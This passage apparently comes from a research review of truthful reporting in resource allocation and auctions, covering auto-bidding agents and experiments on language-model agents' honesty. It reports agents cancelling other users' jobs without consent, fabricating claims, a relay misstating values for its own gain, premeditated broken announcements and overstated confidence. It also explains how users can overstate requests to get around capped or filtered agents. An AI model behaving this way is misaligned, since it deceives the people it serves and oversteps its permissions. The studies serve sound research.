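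The best truthful rule recovers only part of the loss, because any truthful rule must sometimes give people more or less than an all-knowing planner would. In the settings where receiving too much hurts participants least, it beats the naive rule by an average of 12.0 percent when needs vary little and 7.9 percent when they vary a lot. These averages cover every level of scarcity, so they can't be compared directly with the 36.4 percent.

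The assumption that excess hurts the recipient matters most for computing, because a research group with too many machine hours can usually find something to run, while a clinic with too many masks has to store them. If $\alpha$ is zero, a participant who needs 10 hours loses nothing by asking for the full 25. Participants under a cap then have no reason to prefer either lying or honesty, and the planner may run out before it reaches the last one. The model also assumes that the planner visits each participant only once. Groups that return every week might well behave differently, as Soviet factories did when one year's report affected the next year's quota.

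### Keeping participants unsure which lie pays

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, take a different approach to doing without payments for honesty. Their planner sets one subsidy per activity, the same for everybody. An example is a government that subsidizes several fields of research. Firms decide how much effort to put into each field and benefit from their neighbors' work. With a single activity, firm $i$'s payoff is

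$$p\,s_i - \tfrac{1}{2} w_i s_i^2 + \delta\, w_i s_i \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij} s_j,$$

where $p$ is the subsidy, $s_i$ is the firm's effort and $w_i$ is its private cost. $G_{ij}$ is 1 if firm $i$ learns from firm $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is how much that learning is worth.

The best subsidy depends on everyone's private costs and on the whole network. Asking every firm would take too long, so the planner uses a method called Poll. In each round, the planner picks one firm at random, follows two short random paths through that firm's neighbors, combines the answers it collects and adjusts the subsidy slightly. A firm that knew how its answer would affect the subsidy could distort that answer to its own advantage.

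But whether a firm should exaggerate or play down its interest in an activity depends on how much it gains from its neighbors compared with its own work, and it can't calculate that without knowing the network. To keep the firm uncertain, the planner sends it several summaries of the paths through the network and says that only one is genuine, but not which one. At least one of the decoys suggests that exaggerating its interest would backfire, and another suggests that playing it down would.

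Suppose exaggerating gains a firm 3 if summary A is genuine and loses it 2 if summary B is. Understating does the reverse, and telling the truth gains 0. A firm that judges each option by its worst outcome will tell the truth, since either lie could lose it 2. A firm that considers A and B equally likely will lie, since either lie gains it 0.5 on average. An optimistic firm that considers only the best outcome will also lie, since either lie could gain it 3.

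The method therefore depends heavily on how participants deal with uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues assume that participants judge by the worst case, can only scale their answers up or down within known limits, and can't tell the decoys from the real summary. Under these conditions, the most that a participant will want to distort its answer shrinks as the planner's adjustments get smaller. For participants who maximize their expected payoff, as economists usually assume, Zhang and colleagues suggest payments like those in VCG, even though the planner was trying to avoid using money.

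In their simulations with 1,000 participants, nobody told the truth without decoys, 50 to 59 percent did with randomly chosen decoys, and everyone did with designed ones. The last result mostly confirms the theory, because the researchers programmed the participants to judge by the worst case. In a larger simulation, based on a co-authorship network of 317,080 people, they varied participants' pessimism from 0 (pure optimism) to 1 (pure pessimism). The designed decoys eliminated lying at 0.8 and above. They failed for more optimistic participants, because a decoy that makes the worst case worse also makes the best case more tempting.

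Honest answers didn't always produce a better subsidy either. The designed decoys cut the average error in the subsidy from 22 percent to 0.2 percent when network effects were weakest and participants were most alike. The error was 8.9 percent with the designed decoys and 8.6 percent with no decoys when participants were just as similar but network effects were strongest. Strong network effects make Poll's estimates noisier, and in that case the noise caused about as much error as the lies had.

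Participants might also learn to recognize the decoys, for example by comparing the summaries they receive. Strategyproof rules such as DRF don't have this weakness.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Language-model agents now share computing budgets too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether a group of users does better with one agent that serves everybody or with a separate proxy agent for each user and no one in charge of the agents. The shared agent, called a coordinator, is a central planner that receives every request.

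The study used up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. In one, researchers share a budget of tokens, the units of text in which providers measure a model's output. In another, programmers want their changes merged into shared software before a release deadline, but the machines that test the changes can't test them all in time. In a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups of people order food or book a trip together.

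The token budget is the closest to an ordinary cluster. Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs waiting to run overnight, and the budget can't cover them all. Each researcher tells an agent what the jobs are for and when they are due. The agents can check a shared dashboard, message one another and change or cancel any job, including other people's. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the maximum possible with that budget.

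With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent of the optimum and the team of separate agents reached 30 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, they reached 32 and 12 percent. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached 7 percent with Opus and 2 percent with Sonnet.

In large teams, the agents failed because most of them did nothing, not because they fought over tokens. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Jobs start automatically in this environment, so if no agent intervenes, the running jobs use up the budget, and many of them never finish.

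Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a planner that looked only at the total score might reward agents for canceling one another's work.

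### False claims in group orders

In the food and travel scenarios, one user makes a specific request, such as for only a side dish or for an early meal because of medication. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams did worse partly because of timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message arrived.

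The agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues counted these as fabrications and found at least one in 58 percent of team runs with Opus 5 and 53 percent with Sonnet 5. Those rates are high for planning a group dinner, but it isn't clear that any of the false reporting was strategic, because the definition covers careless guesses as well as lies told to get a user's way. An experiment designed to test agents' honesty would reveal more about their motives. A Claude model did the counting, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against those of people. They also say they can't show that fabrications caused the teams' poor results.

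### Teams that beat the coordinator

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to repair the teams, with considerable success. The table gives average scores for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order.

| Environment | Coordinator | Team | Team with the strongest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
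| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

For the token budget, the fix was to add a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead beat leaderless teams at every size, whether only the lead could change jobs or it just gave advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of 4 and 8 also beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

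This comparison slightly favors the teams. The lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator told to rank by value might also have improved.

In the software release, everyone learned the release manager's order of priority, and the lead announced at the start which change would miss the deadline. The 97 percent figure comes from only five runs of each of three scenarios. Opus 5 did about as well without a lead, as long as its agents knew the order of priority. At the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions, such as to book an urgent patient the same day, before ending the call, instead of suggesting a waiting list.

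For group orders, a simple software check worked better than a lead. It blocked an agent from checking out until it had read all its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 73 percent succeeded with the check, compared with 47 percent when only a lead could check out and 46 percent in a plain rerun.

These fixes mostly supply missing information or make somebody responsible for deciding. None of them gives a user a reason to be honest.

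### Requests from a script

The users in the study were scripts, and they couldn't be dishonest because the researchers set each job's value from the priority that its user's message conveyed. The coordinator's 64 percent is therefore its score with honest users. It may do much worse with users who exaggerate, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't test this.

One of their four-user scenarios shows how much a lie could change a planner's decision. The budget is 100 million tokens, and the jobs would need 288 million. Nadia has 40 tests that need 72 million tokens, and a product launch depends on the results. Viktor wants 10 runs for a paper, at 5.4 million each. Omar has 40 routine tests that need 72 million. Rosa has a two-stage job that needs 90 million, but she says it is for an experiment she hasn't scheduled and "Friday is genuinely fine". With these reports, a planner could run all of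 Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs for 99 million tokens.

Suppose Rosa says her job is as urgent as Nadia's. In the study's scoring, Rosa's full job is worth 24 points and Nadia's full set of tests is worth 16, before adjusting for priority. If the planner believed Rosa, it would be right to run her job, which would leave enough tokens for only five of Nadia's tests. Rosa would gain a whole night's computing by changing one sentence, and the planner has no obvious way to check when she needs the results.

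The budget here is 35 percent of what the users want, close to the 40 percent at which Salamat and colleagues found the largest loss from ignoring strategic reports. Their model is too different for the 36.4 percent figure to apply here, but their result suggests that a shortage of this size leaves users plenty of room to exaggerate.

A team of separate agents would also be exposed to padded requests, since Rosa's agent would presumably repeat what she told it. A lead that ranks strictly by value might make the problem worse, because a user who admits that a job can wait should expect to get nothing. Under the lead's instructions, a zero allocation is "a normal, defensible outcome", and candor should earn credit and explanation but not resources.

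Max-min fairness would remove the temptation to exaggerate urgency by giving each user 25 million tokens whatever they claimed. Nadia could then complete 13 of her 40 launch tests, and Omar 13 of his routine ones.

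## Users who misdescribe themselves to their own AI agent

Rosa, whose job could wait until Friday, had a reason to exaggerate to a planner that was also serving her competitors. Users can also have a reason, though a less obvious one, to mislead an agent that works only for them. The agent acts on the description it receives, and the true description may not lead to the action that serves the user best. Ana had this problem because her cautious agent bid only 60 percent of whatever value she named.

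### Advertisers and their automated bidders

Online advertisers already face this choice. An auction decides which ad appears on a page, and there are too many auctions for a person to bid in each one, so many advertisers give an automated bidder a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible, and a limit, such as a total budget or a maximum average cost per sale.

An ad platform often runs almost everything except the choice of each advertiser's budget and target return. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, describe markets where the platform supplies the bidding software, predicts what each ad slot is worth to each advertiser and writes the auction rules. The platform still has to ask advertisers for their budgets and target returns, so *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) treats them as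 private information.

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example in which an advertiser wins more by understating her budget. She and a rival compete for four slots, each sold in a second-price auction.

| Value to | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Her rival | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

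The user has a budget of 20, and her rival has a budget of 49. Each agent picks one percentage and bids that percentage of its user's value for each slot. The percentages are stable if neither agent could win a more valuable set of slots within its budget.

If she reports 20, 70 percent for her agent and 91 percent for the rival's are stable, and she wins slots 1 and 2 for 19.11. If she reports 10, 100 percent and about 22 percent are stable, and she wins slots 1, 2 and 3 for 10. The rival already pays 20 for slot 4, and outbidding her on slot 3 would cost another 30, which is just over its budget. The rival's agent can therefore bid low on the first three slots, and in a second-price auction those low bids are the prices she pays.

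The lie does not reliably help her. With an honest budget, the agents could also have settled on 100 and 43 percent, winning her the same three slots. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe three slots as the only stable outcome after the lie, but 54 and 110 percent also pass their tests and would leave her with only slot 1.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object to the standard of honesty that such examples violate. That standard requires the worst outcome of an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. They instead compare the worst outcome of honesty with the worst outcome of lying, and do the same for the best outcomes. By their standard, second-price auctions give advertisers no reason to understate the most they will pay per sale. This holds for any number of advertisers if agents can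 bid freely on each slot, and for two advertisers if agents must use a single percentage across all slots. The result doesn't cover budgets.

Advertisers may also find it hard to work out which lie would benefit them. Li and Tang prove that even approximating a stable outcome is computationally hard in general. They also show that changing one advertiser's target can set off responses that shift the whole market, so demanding a higher return sometimes brings in more revenue.

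First-price auctions don't remove an advertiser's reason to lie to its agent when agents bid as well as they can. They do if each agent has to bid a single percentage of value on all slots, but Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that an advertiser might then gain by splitting one campaign into several with different limits, much as a bidder might pose as two people. They also find that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition for every slot is intense.

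### Lying to change what a rival's agent learns

The budget lie works by changing how the rival's agent behaves. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this effect in general. In its model, each user describes their situation once to a learning agent, and the agents then play the same game against one another many times. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout. The agents learn in a way that drives their average regret toward zero. The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which each user chooses only what to tell their agent.

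In one of their examples, two firms each decide how much to produce. With the original figures scaled up to whole numbers, the market price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 60 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost per unit.

| Costs reported by firms A and B | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 (both true) | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
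| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

Firm A's agent overproduces if it believes that a unit costs 45. Firm B's agent learns to cut back in response, and Firm A gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. Firm A's agent would not have found this strategy with the true cost, because it looks for the best response to its rival's past output and does not account for the rival adapting.

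The last row is the equilibrium between the two users, where neither firm can gain by changing its report while the other's stays the same. Both firms earn less than if they had both been honest, but buyers get a lower price. In some other games, both users gain from lying, and in a class of two-player games with opposed interests, each gets exactly what honesty would have brought.

### The first-price and second-price auctions trade places

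Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), a companion paper, applies the same model to repeated auctions. It finds that users should be honest with their agents in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one, the reverse of the usual advice for people who bid for themselves.

Suppose an item is worth 40 cents to one user and 50 cents to another, and a second-price auction sells one like it every minute. If both users tell their agents the truth, the first user's agent almost always loses. If the first user tells her agent that the item is worth a dollar, the agent soon learns to bid above 50 cents every time. She then wins at an average price of about 27 cents and makes a profit.

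The price is so low because the losing agent stops learning. Once it loses every auction, all its bids earn nothing, so it has no reason to prefer 50 cents to 10. It keeps spreading its bids over the whole range, and the winner pays whatever it bids. The losing user could thwart the winner's strategy by exaggerating too. The winner pays at least roughly half the value the loser reports to his agent, so if he claimed 80 cents or more, she would lose money by winning.

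In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it keeps looking for a lower bid that still wins. If it goes too low, the other agent starts winning and learns to bid more. Both end up bidding close to the lower of the two reported values. The users therefore get the result of a textbook second-price auction, in which they do best by reporting their true values. The proof covers two agents that rarely repeat actions that have done badly, and it assumes that their bidding settles into a stable pattern.

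*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the second-price result depends on how fast the agents learn. With one common learning method, the losing agent does learn to bid its user's reported value if it learns strictly faster than the winner.

Aggarwal and colleagues also propose letting the lower bidder win occasionally at random, with prices that make bidding the reported value strictly better than any other bid. The losing agent then keeps getting evidence about which bids are good. Both agents learn to bid what their users reported, and the gain from misreporting disappears in the long run. Random wins sometimes give the item to the wrong person, so they suggest using plenty of randomness at first, then switching to ordinary second-price auctions at a time fixed in advance. They assume that each user's value stays the same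 and that agents find out after every auction what each possible bid would have earned.

### Within-range regret

In these examples, the temptation to lie depends on the auction, the agents and what each user wants. Dube reduces it to one number. Let $\theta$ be the truth about the user and $\pi(t)$ the action the agent takes when the user reports $t$. Let $R$ be the set of all actions that some report would produce, and $U(a)$ the user's average payoff from action $a$. The agent's within-range regret is

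$$W = \max_{a \in R} U(a) - U(\pi(\theta)),$$

the difference between the best action the user could have steered the agent to and the action that honesty produces.

$W$ is also the most the user can gain by lying. Every report produces some action in $R$, and every action in $R$ has a report that produces it, so the best payoff from any report equals the best payoff from any action in $R$. Subtracting the payoff from honesty gives the largest gain from lying, which is therefore $W$.

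The "within-range" restriction matters because there may be excellent actions that no report would produce. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret averaged 1.17, while regret measured against all possible actions averaged 1.64. An agent can have a low $W$ and still be bad. For example, an agent that ignores its user and always bids 10 has a $W$ of zero, because no report changes its bid.

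If an agent bids whatever value its user reports, $W$ is zero in a second-price auction, because bidding the true value is best. In a first-price auction, suppose the item is worth 200 to the user and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. An honest user wins two auctions in three but gains nothing, because she pays what the item is worth to her. A bid of $b$ would gain her $(200-b) \times b/300$ on average, which is highest at $b = 100$. So she should report 100, and $W$ is 33.3.

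Users of this agent do best by being honest with it in a second-price auction, while users of Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents do best by being honest in a first-price auction. The auction rule alone is therefore not enough to predict whether users will be honest with their agents.

Dube regards the identity as a generalization of their result, but applying it to learning agents takes care because $W$ holds the other agents fixed. In the two-firm example, producing 20 units is the best response to a rival that produces 20, so $W$ appears to be zero when both are honest. Yet firm A raised its profit from 400 to 450 by lying. Getting the right answer requires treating the agent's whole course of learning as its action, so that the payoff includes the rival's reaction.

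### Limits on what an agent may bid

When a user or platform restricts what an agent can do, the restriction can give the user a reason to lie to it. Suppose a prudence rule keeps the agent from bidding more than 40 percent of the stated value in the first-price auction above, where the best bid is 100, or 50 percent of the true value. If the user is honest, the agent bids 80 and she gains 32 on average. If she overstates her value by a factor of 1.25 and says 250, the agent bids 100 and she gains 33.3 on average. The agent can still make the best bid under the rule, but only if the user overstates her value.

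Dube proves that when the user has a single best action, no limit on an agent can be binding, truthful, and capability-preserving at once. A limit is *binding* if an honest report no longer produces the best action, *truthful* if no other report does better than an honest one, and *capability-preserving* if some report still produces the best action. The table shows three limits on an agent that would otherwise bid half the stated value.

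| Limit | Bid after an honest report | Gain from honesty | Gain from the best report | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of the stated value | 80 | 32 | 33.3 | Truthful |
| Never more than 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 | Capability-preserving |
| Never more than 150 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Binding |

If some report still gets the user a bid of 100, and an honest report does as well as any other, then an honest report must also produce a bid of 100, so the limit isn't binding.

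An honest user always loses something under a limit that binds, and the limit's design determines whether she can recover the loss by lying. She loses 1.3 under the first limit and can recover all of it, but she loses 12 under the second and can recover none.

Whether a limit on the agent's bids gives the user a reason to lie also depends on where it applies. She has no reason to lie if the agent picks the best bid from a permitted set, even if the set leaves out the bid she would most like. She often does have one if a filter trims the bid after the agent has chosen it. Dube extends this to language models, where a safety layer gives users a reason to misdescribe what they want if it changes the response to an honest request but leaves their preferred response obtainable.

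All of this concerns one user at a time, with the others honest. A limit that seems harmless to each user separately can still hurt them as a group. In Dube's example, two users get 4 each if both cooperate, and either can always get 3 by playing safe. A user who cooperates while the other plays safe gets nothing. If the other user is equally likely to do either, cooperating is worth only 2 on average, less than the 3 from playing safe, so a limit that forbids it seems harmless. But the limit also prevents the two from cooperating with each other, which lowers their total from 8 to 6.

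### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026 Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding agents in the same first-price auction. Each model had instructions to maximize its client's expected gain. Dube gave each model 25 different values for the item, from 50 to 650, and recorded its bids. A soft cap, which the models didn't know about, then kept the first 40 of each bid and 40 percent of the rest, so a bid of 100 became 64.

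With every model, a client could gain by overstating the item's value. Seventeen of the models always bid half the stated value, up to 300. A client with an item worth 200 would gain 29.0 by being honest and 33.3 by claiming it was worth 375. Averaged over five true values from 100 to 300, lying to these models gained 5.79, and the best report was 1.76 times the true value. The smallest gain with any model was 2.24. Dube attributes the lower figures for some small models to imprecise bidding, so they aren't a sign that honesty is more worthwhile with these models.

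The models weren't dishonest. Once a model bids half the stated value, the rest of the result follows from the arithmetic of the cap, so the test mainly shows that many current models bid well enough for the theory to apply to them. Because no clients took part, it doesn't show how many users would work out which lie benefits them.

Dube also tried a second-price auction with five of the models, one from each company. Honesty would have been the best strategy in that auction without the cap, but with the cap, overstating was still better than honesty at four of the five true values.

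Dube also tested possible fixes. When a hard cap of 40 replaced the soft cap, lying gained nothing with any of the 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 because of the cap. Using the same five models as before, Dube then compared three ways of applying a limit. The table shows the average gain from lying.

| Model | Soft cap, hidden | Soft cap, formula disclosed | Choice from a list of permitted bids |
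|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 8.98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.50 | 9.39 |

The list offered bids of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the stated value. Four models chose half, which was best for an honest client. GPT-4o chose three quarters, so its clients would have done best to understate the value by about a third. Telling models the cap's formula helped the two that could work backward from it, but the other three overcorrected and gave clients more reason to lie than before. The list and the cap didn't permit quite the same bids, although the best bid was available under both in nearly every case.

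Dube chose the cap for the experiment, so the results don't show how strongly the limits in commercial products tempt users to lie. The theory also treats each agent as a fixed rule that turns reports into actions. A real agent might remember that its client's last three items were worth far less than she claimed, and start discounting what she says. Any update to the model can change $W$, so a provider would have to measure it again after each update.

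### What the planner learns from the agents

A planner that receives reports only from agents can make the right decision even when users lie to their agents. If Ana tells her cautious agent that her value is 13.33, it bids 8, which is her true value, and the second-price rule works as intended. Dube proves a general version. If the planner's rule is strategyproof and, despite the limits on agents, every user can still get their agent to send the message that is best for that user, there is an equilibrium in which users inflate their reports and the planner makes the same decisions and charges the same payments as it would without the limits.

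But users have to know how their agents work. If Ana doesn't, her honest report loses her the slot to Ben, who values it less, so the decision is wrong even though everyone has been honest. The planner can't detect the mistake, because a low bid could come from a cautious agent or from someone who doesn't much want the slot. Reading users' instructions to their agents wouldn't help either, since an experienced user in Ana's position would have written 13.33 instead of the true value.

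A platform that supplies the agents can test them together with its own rule, as Dube did, by giving them a range of descriptions and comparing the results. Calculating $W$ exactly can be intractable, but a platform can estimate it from samples. Testing is much harder if users bring their own agents. Some agents might give users a reason to be honest only in a second-price auction and others only in a first-price one, so the planner may have no rule that gives every user a reason to be honest.

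The planner could bypass the agents and ask users directly. In *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026) design strategyproof auctions for a single item in which each bidder reports a value and a minimum return. Someone who values the item at 8 and insists on a return of twice her payment can pay at most 4, and the auction is based essentially on these maximum payments. The designer can bring its revenue as close as desired to the maximum for any strategyproof auction without random outcomes. If nobody demands more than twice what they pay, that maximum is at least half of what the best strategyproof auction of any kind would raise. But advertisers would have to know what each slot is worth to them, and at present the platform often makes that prediction.

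An agent that refuses to lie to the planner can also give its user a reason to lie to the agent. If Rosa tells such an agent that Friday is fine, it will pass that on, and she may get no tokens tonight. She can instead claim that her job is urgent, and the agent will repeat the claim in good faith. In Dube's terms, the agent's honesty is a limit that binds but leaves the message she wants obtainable, so the limit can't also be truthful. A test of the agent's honesty would find nothing wrong, because Rosa made the false statement.

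## Experiments on whether AI agents report truthfully

Rosa's hypothetical agent was scrupulous and repeated her false claim in good faith. A real agent might invent the claim itself, or might misreport even under a rule that gives it no reason to. Experiments with language models test whether agents tell the truth when truth is their best report, whether they lie when lying benefits them, and whether people become less honest when an agent reports for them. The simulated AI drivers in Manhattan provide little evidence on these questions because they had no way to state a falsehood, and the fabrications in *Worse Together* may have been careless guesses rather than deliberate lies.

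### When truth is the best report

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets where five agents each want one of five places, such as jobs or nursery places. Each agent submits a ranking, and a rule assigns the places. The prompts included the goal of getting a place as high as possible on the agent's true list, a step-by-step explanation of the rule, and everyone else's true preferences. They did not include the rule's name or whether honesty was best. Knowing the others' preferences makes a profitable lie easier to find, so this is a demanding test of whether agents report truthfully.

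Three of the rules are strategyproof for the agents submitting rankings:

- **Random order.** The planner goes through the agents in random order and gives each one the best place still available on its list.
- **Deferred acceptance.** Each agent applies to its first choice. Each employer or school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and the rejected agents apply to their next choice.
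- **Top trading cycles.** Each agent points to its favorite place, and each place points to the agent it ranks highest. Following the pointers always leads to at least one closed loop. Everyone in a loop gets the place they are pointing to and leaves, and the rest point again.

A fourth rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, removes applications that displaced somebody else without helping the applicant, then runs the procedure again. This can give agents better places, but an agent can sometimes gain by lying.

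| Rule | Strategyproof? | Honest rankings by language models | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. Comparing them with the models' figures is fair for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because people and models faced the same preferences. The comparison is rougher for the other two rows because the instructions differed.

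Under deferred acceptance, the models reported truthfully much more often than people did, but a strategyproof rule did not guarantee truthful reports. Gemini misreported more often under top trading cycles, where lying can't help, than under the adjusted rule, where it sometimes can. GPT-5.2 misreported more often under the adjusted rule. It also misreported more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the problem was the same.

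Complexity is a plausible explanation. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) uses Shengwu Li's concept of obvious strategyproofness. Roughly, a procedure is obviously strategyproof if an agent can see that truth is best without working through what the others might do. Picking in turn from whatever is left passes this test, since each agent takes the best thing available. Top trading cycles takes more thought, because an agent has to see that pointing to its true favorite can't make it miss a good loop later.

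Deferred acceptance doesn't make it obvious that honesty is the best strategy either, but the models were nearly always honest under it. They may have remembered the best strategy, since their written reasoning sometimes named both it and the mechanism, although the prompt mentioned neither. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because top trading cycles is a textbook rule too. Still, a model can't recall the best strategy for a rule that a company has just invented, so results from famous rules may make models look more honest than they would be under new ones.

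The sample prompt for ordinary deferred acceptance in the paper's appendix includes the extra steps of the adjusted version. This is probably a copying mistake, but if agents did receive the same text for both versions, the gap between 95 and 87 percent needs another explanation.

### When lying pays

The same experiment included the Boston rule, which Boston once used to assign pupils to schools. The rule makes each round of acceptances final. An agent rejected by a popular first-choice employer may find that its second choice has already hired somebody, so it can do better by listing the second choice first. The models misreported far more often under this rule, and many of those that did got a better place than they would have if every agent had reported truthfully. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, misreporting often left them worse off.

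This is the clearest evidence that the models' honesty depends on incentives, because the agents, preferences and goal stayed the same and only the rule changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report an experiment in which a coordinator sends two drones to explore squares on a grid, each worth 2, 1, 0 or −1. The coordinator can reach only the first drone, which must relay the target squares and their values to the second. The second drone picks a square, and the first then picks one of those left. Over eight trials, each with four rounds of four targets, the first drone misstated 72 of 128 values, or 56 percent. The rate in individual trials ranged from 37.5 to 75 percent.

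The relay was instructed to prioritize the team's total score, then its own score, which makes the result look rather different. Here is the first round of a trial that the paper prints in full.

| True value | Value the relay reported | Who took the square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | The relay |
| 1 | 2 | The partner |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| −1 | −1 | Nobody |

The pair scored 3, the maximum. If the relay had been honest, the partner would presumably have taken the 2 and left the 1, and the total would have been the same. The lie only moved one point from the partner to the relay. In each of the other three rounds, the relay also understated the 2 and reported the 1 as a 2, and the partner took the 1.

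The relay did what its instructions rewarded. They let it pursue its own score whenever the team didn't suffer, nobody told it that honesty mattered, and its partner had no way to check what it said. Huang and colleagues describe the lying as a "calibrated response" to these pressures, which seems right. They didn't test a relay that cared only about the team, so the experiment can't show how much of the lying came from the goal of raising its own score. The partner could easily verify the values if the coordinator digitally signed its message, because the relay could then withhold them but couldn't alter them.

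### Announcements and private plans

An agent's false statement may be planned, or it may be a mistake or a sudden change of mind. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases. Five agents play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately writes down what it plans to announce and what it plans to do, then makes a public announcement, and then acts. The paper classifies a broken announcement as premeditated if the planned action already differed from the planned announcement and the agent followed its plan.

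Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 on six well-known games, with 20 trials in each condition. In the settings where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaks were stated beforehand in the agent's written plan. The researchers caution that the plan is also text generated by the model and may not reflect whatever produced the action.

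The game mattered enormously. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3 percent in Weakest Link, where everybody's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent and Llama from 10.2 to 98.6. (The paper states that "the same model" went from 0 to 98.6 percent, but the zero is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's.)

An agent can break its word in a way that benefits the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal while the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each. It isn't clear why the Llama agents lied. A planner that counted broken promises would rate the two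 groups as equally bad, though the Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly.

Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2 instead broke more announcements over time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. The share it broke rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent by the fifth round. Very few of these breaches were premeditated, so the agents seem to have backed out after hearing the others.

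In groups that mixed models, some models also treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as non-binding talk. Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points between models in the same group, which appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A planner that serves users with different agents could face the same problem, since one agent may mean "I will take this job" as a promise and another only as an opening remark.

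These announcements are about the agent's own next move, though, not a user's needs or costs. The closest earlier case is that of the couriers in Singapore, who accepted deliveries they didn't intend to make.

### Agents that overstate their own ability

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies agents' reports of how likely they are to succeed at a task, which matter more directly to a planner. In its model, a user hears how confident the agent is, then either does the task herself or pays the agent to try. The agent collects its fee even if it fails.

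Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a user, doing it herself takes effort she counts as a loss of 6, and the agent charges 2. Doing it herself leaves her with 4. If the agent's chance of success is $\rho$, delegating leaves her with $10\rho - 2$ on average, so she should delegate when $\rho$ is above 0.6. Say the agent has a 90 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 30 percent chance on the rest.

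| Agent's reports | What the user does | Her average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Delegates the easy tasks, does the hard ones herself | (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 |
| Always "90 percent" | Delegates everything | (7 + 1)/2 = 4 |

With an agent that always claims to be confident, she does no better than she would with no agent at all.

Concern for reputation doesn't fully prevent misreporting. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed that the agent always told the truth, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. The agent would then bluff, because bluffing wouldn't damage its reputation.

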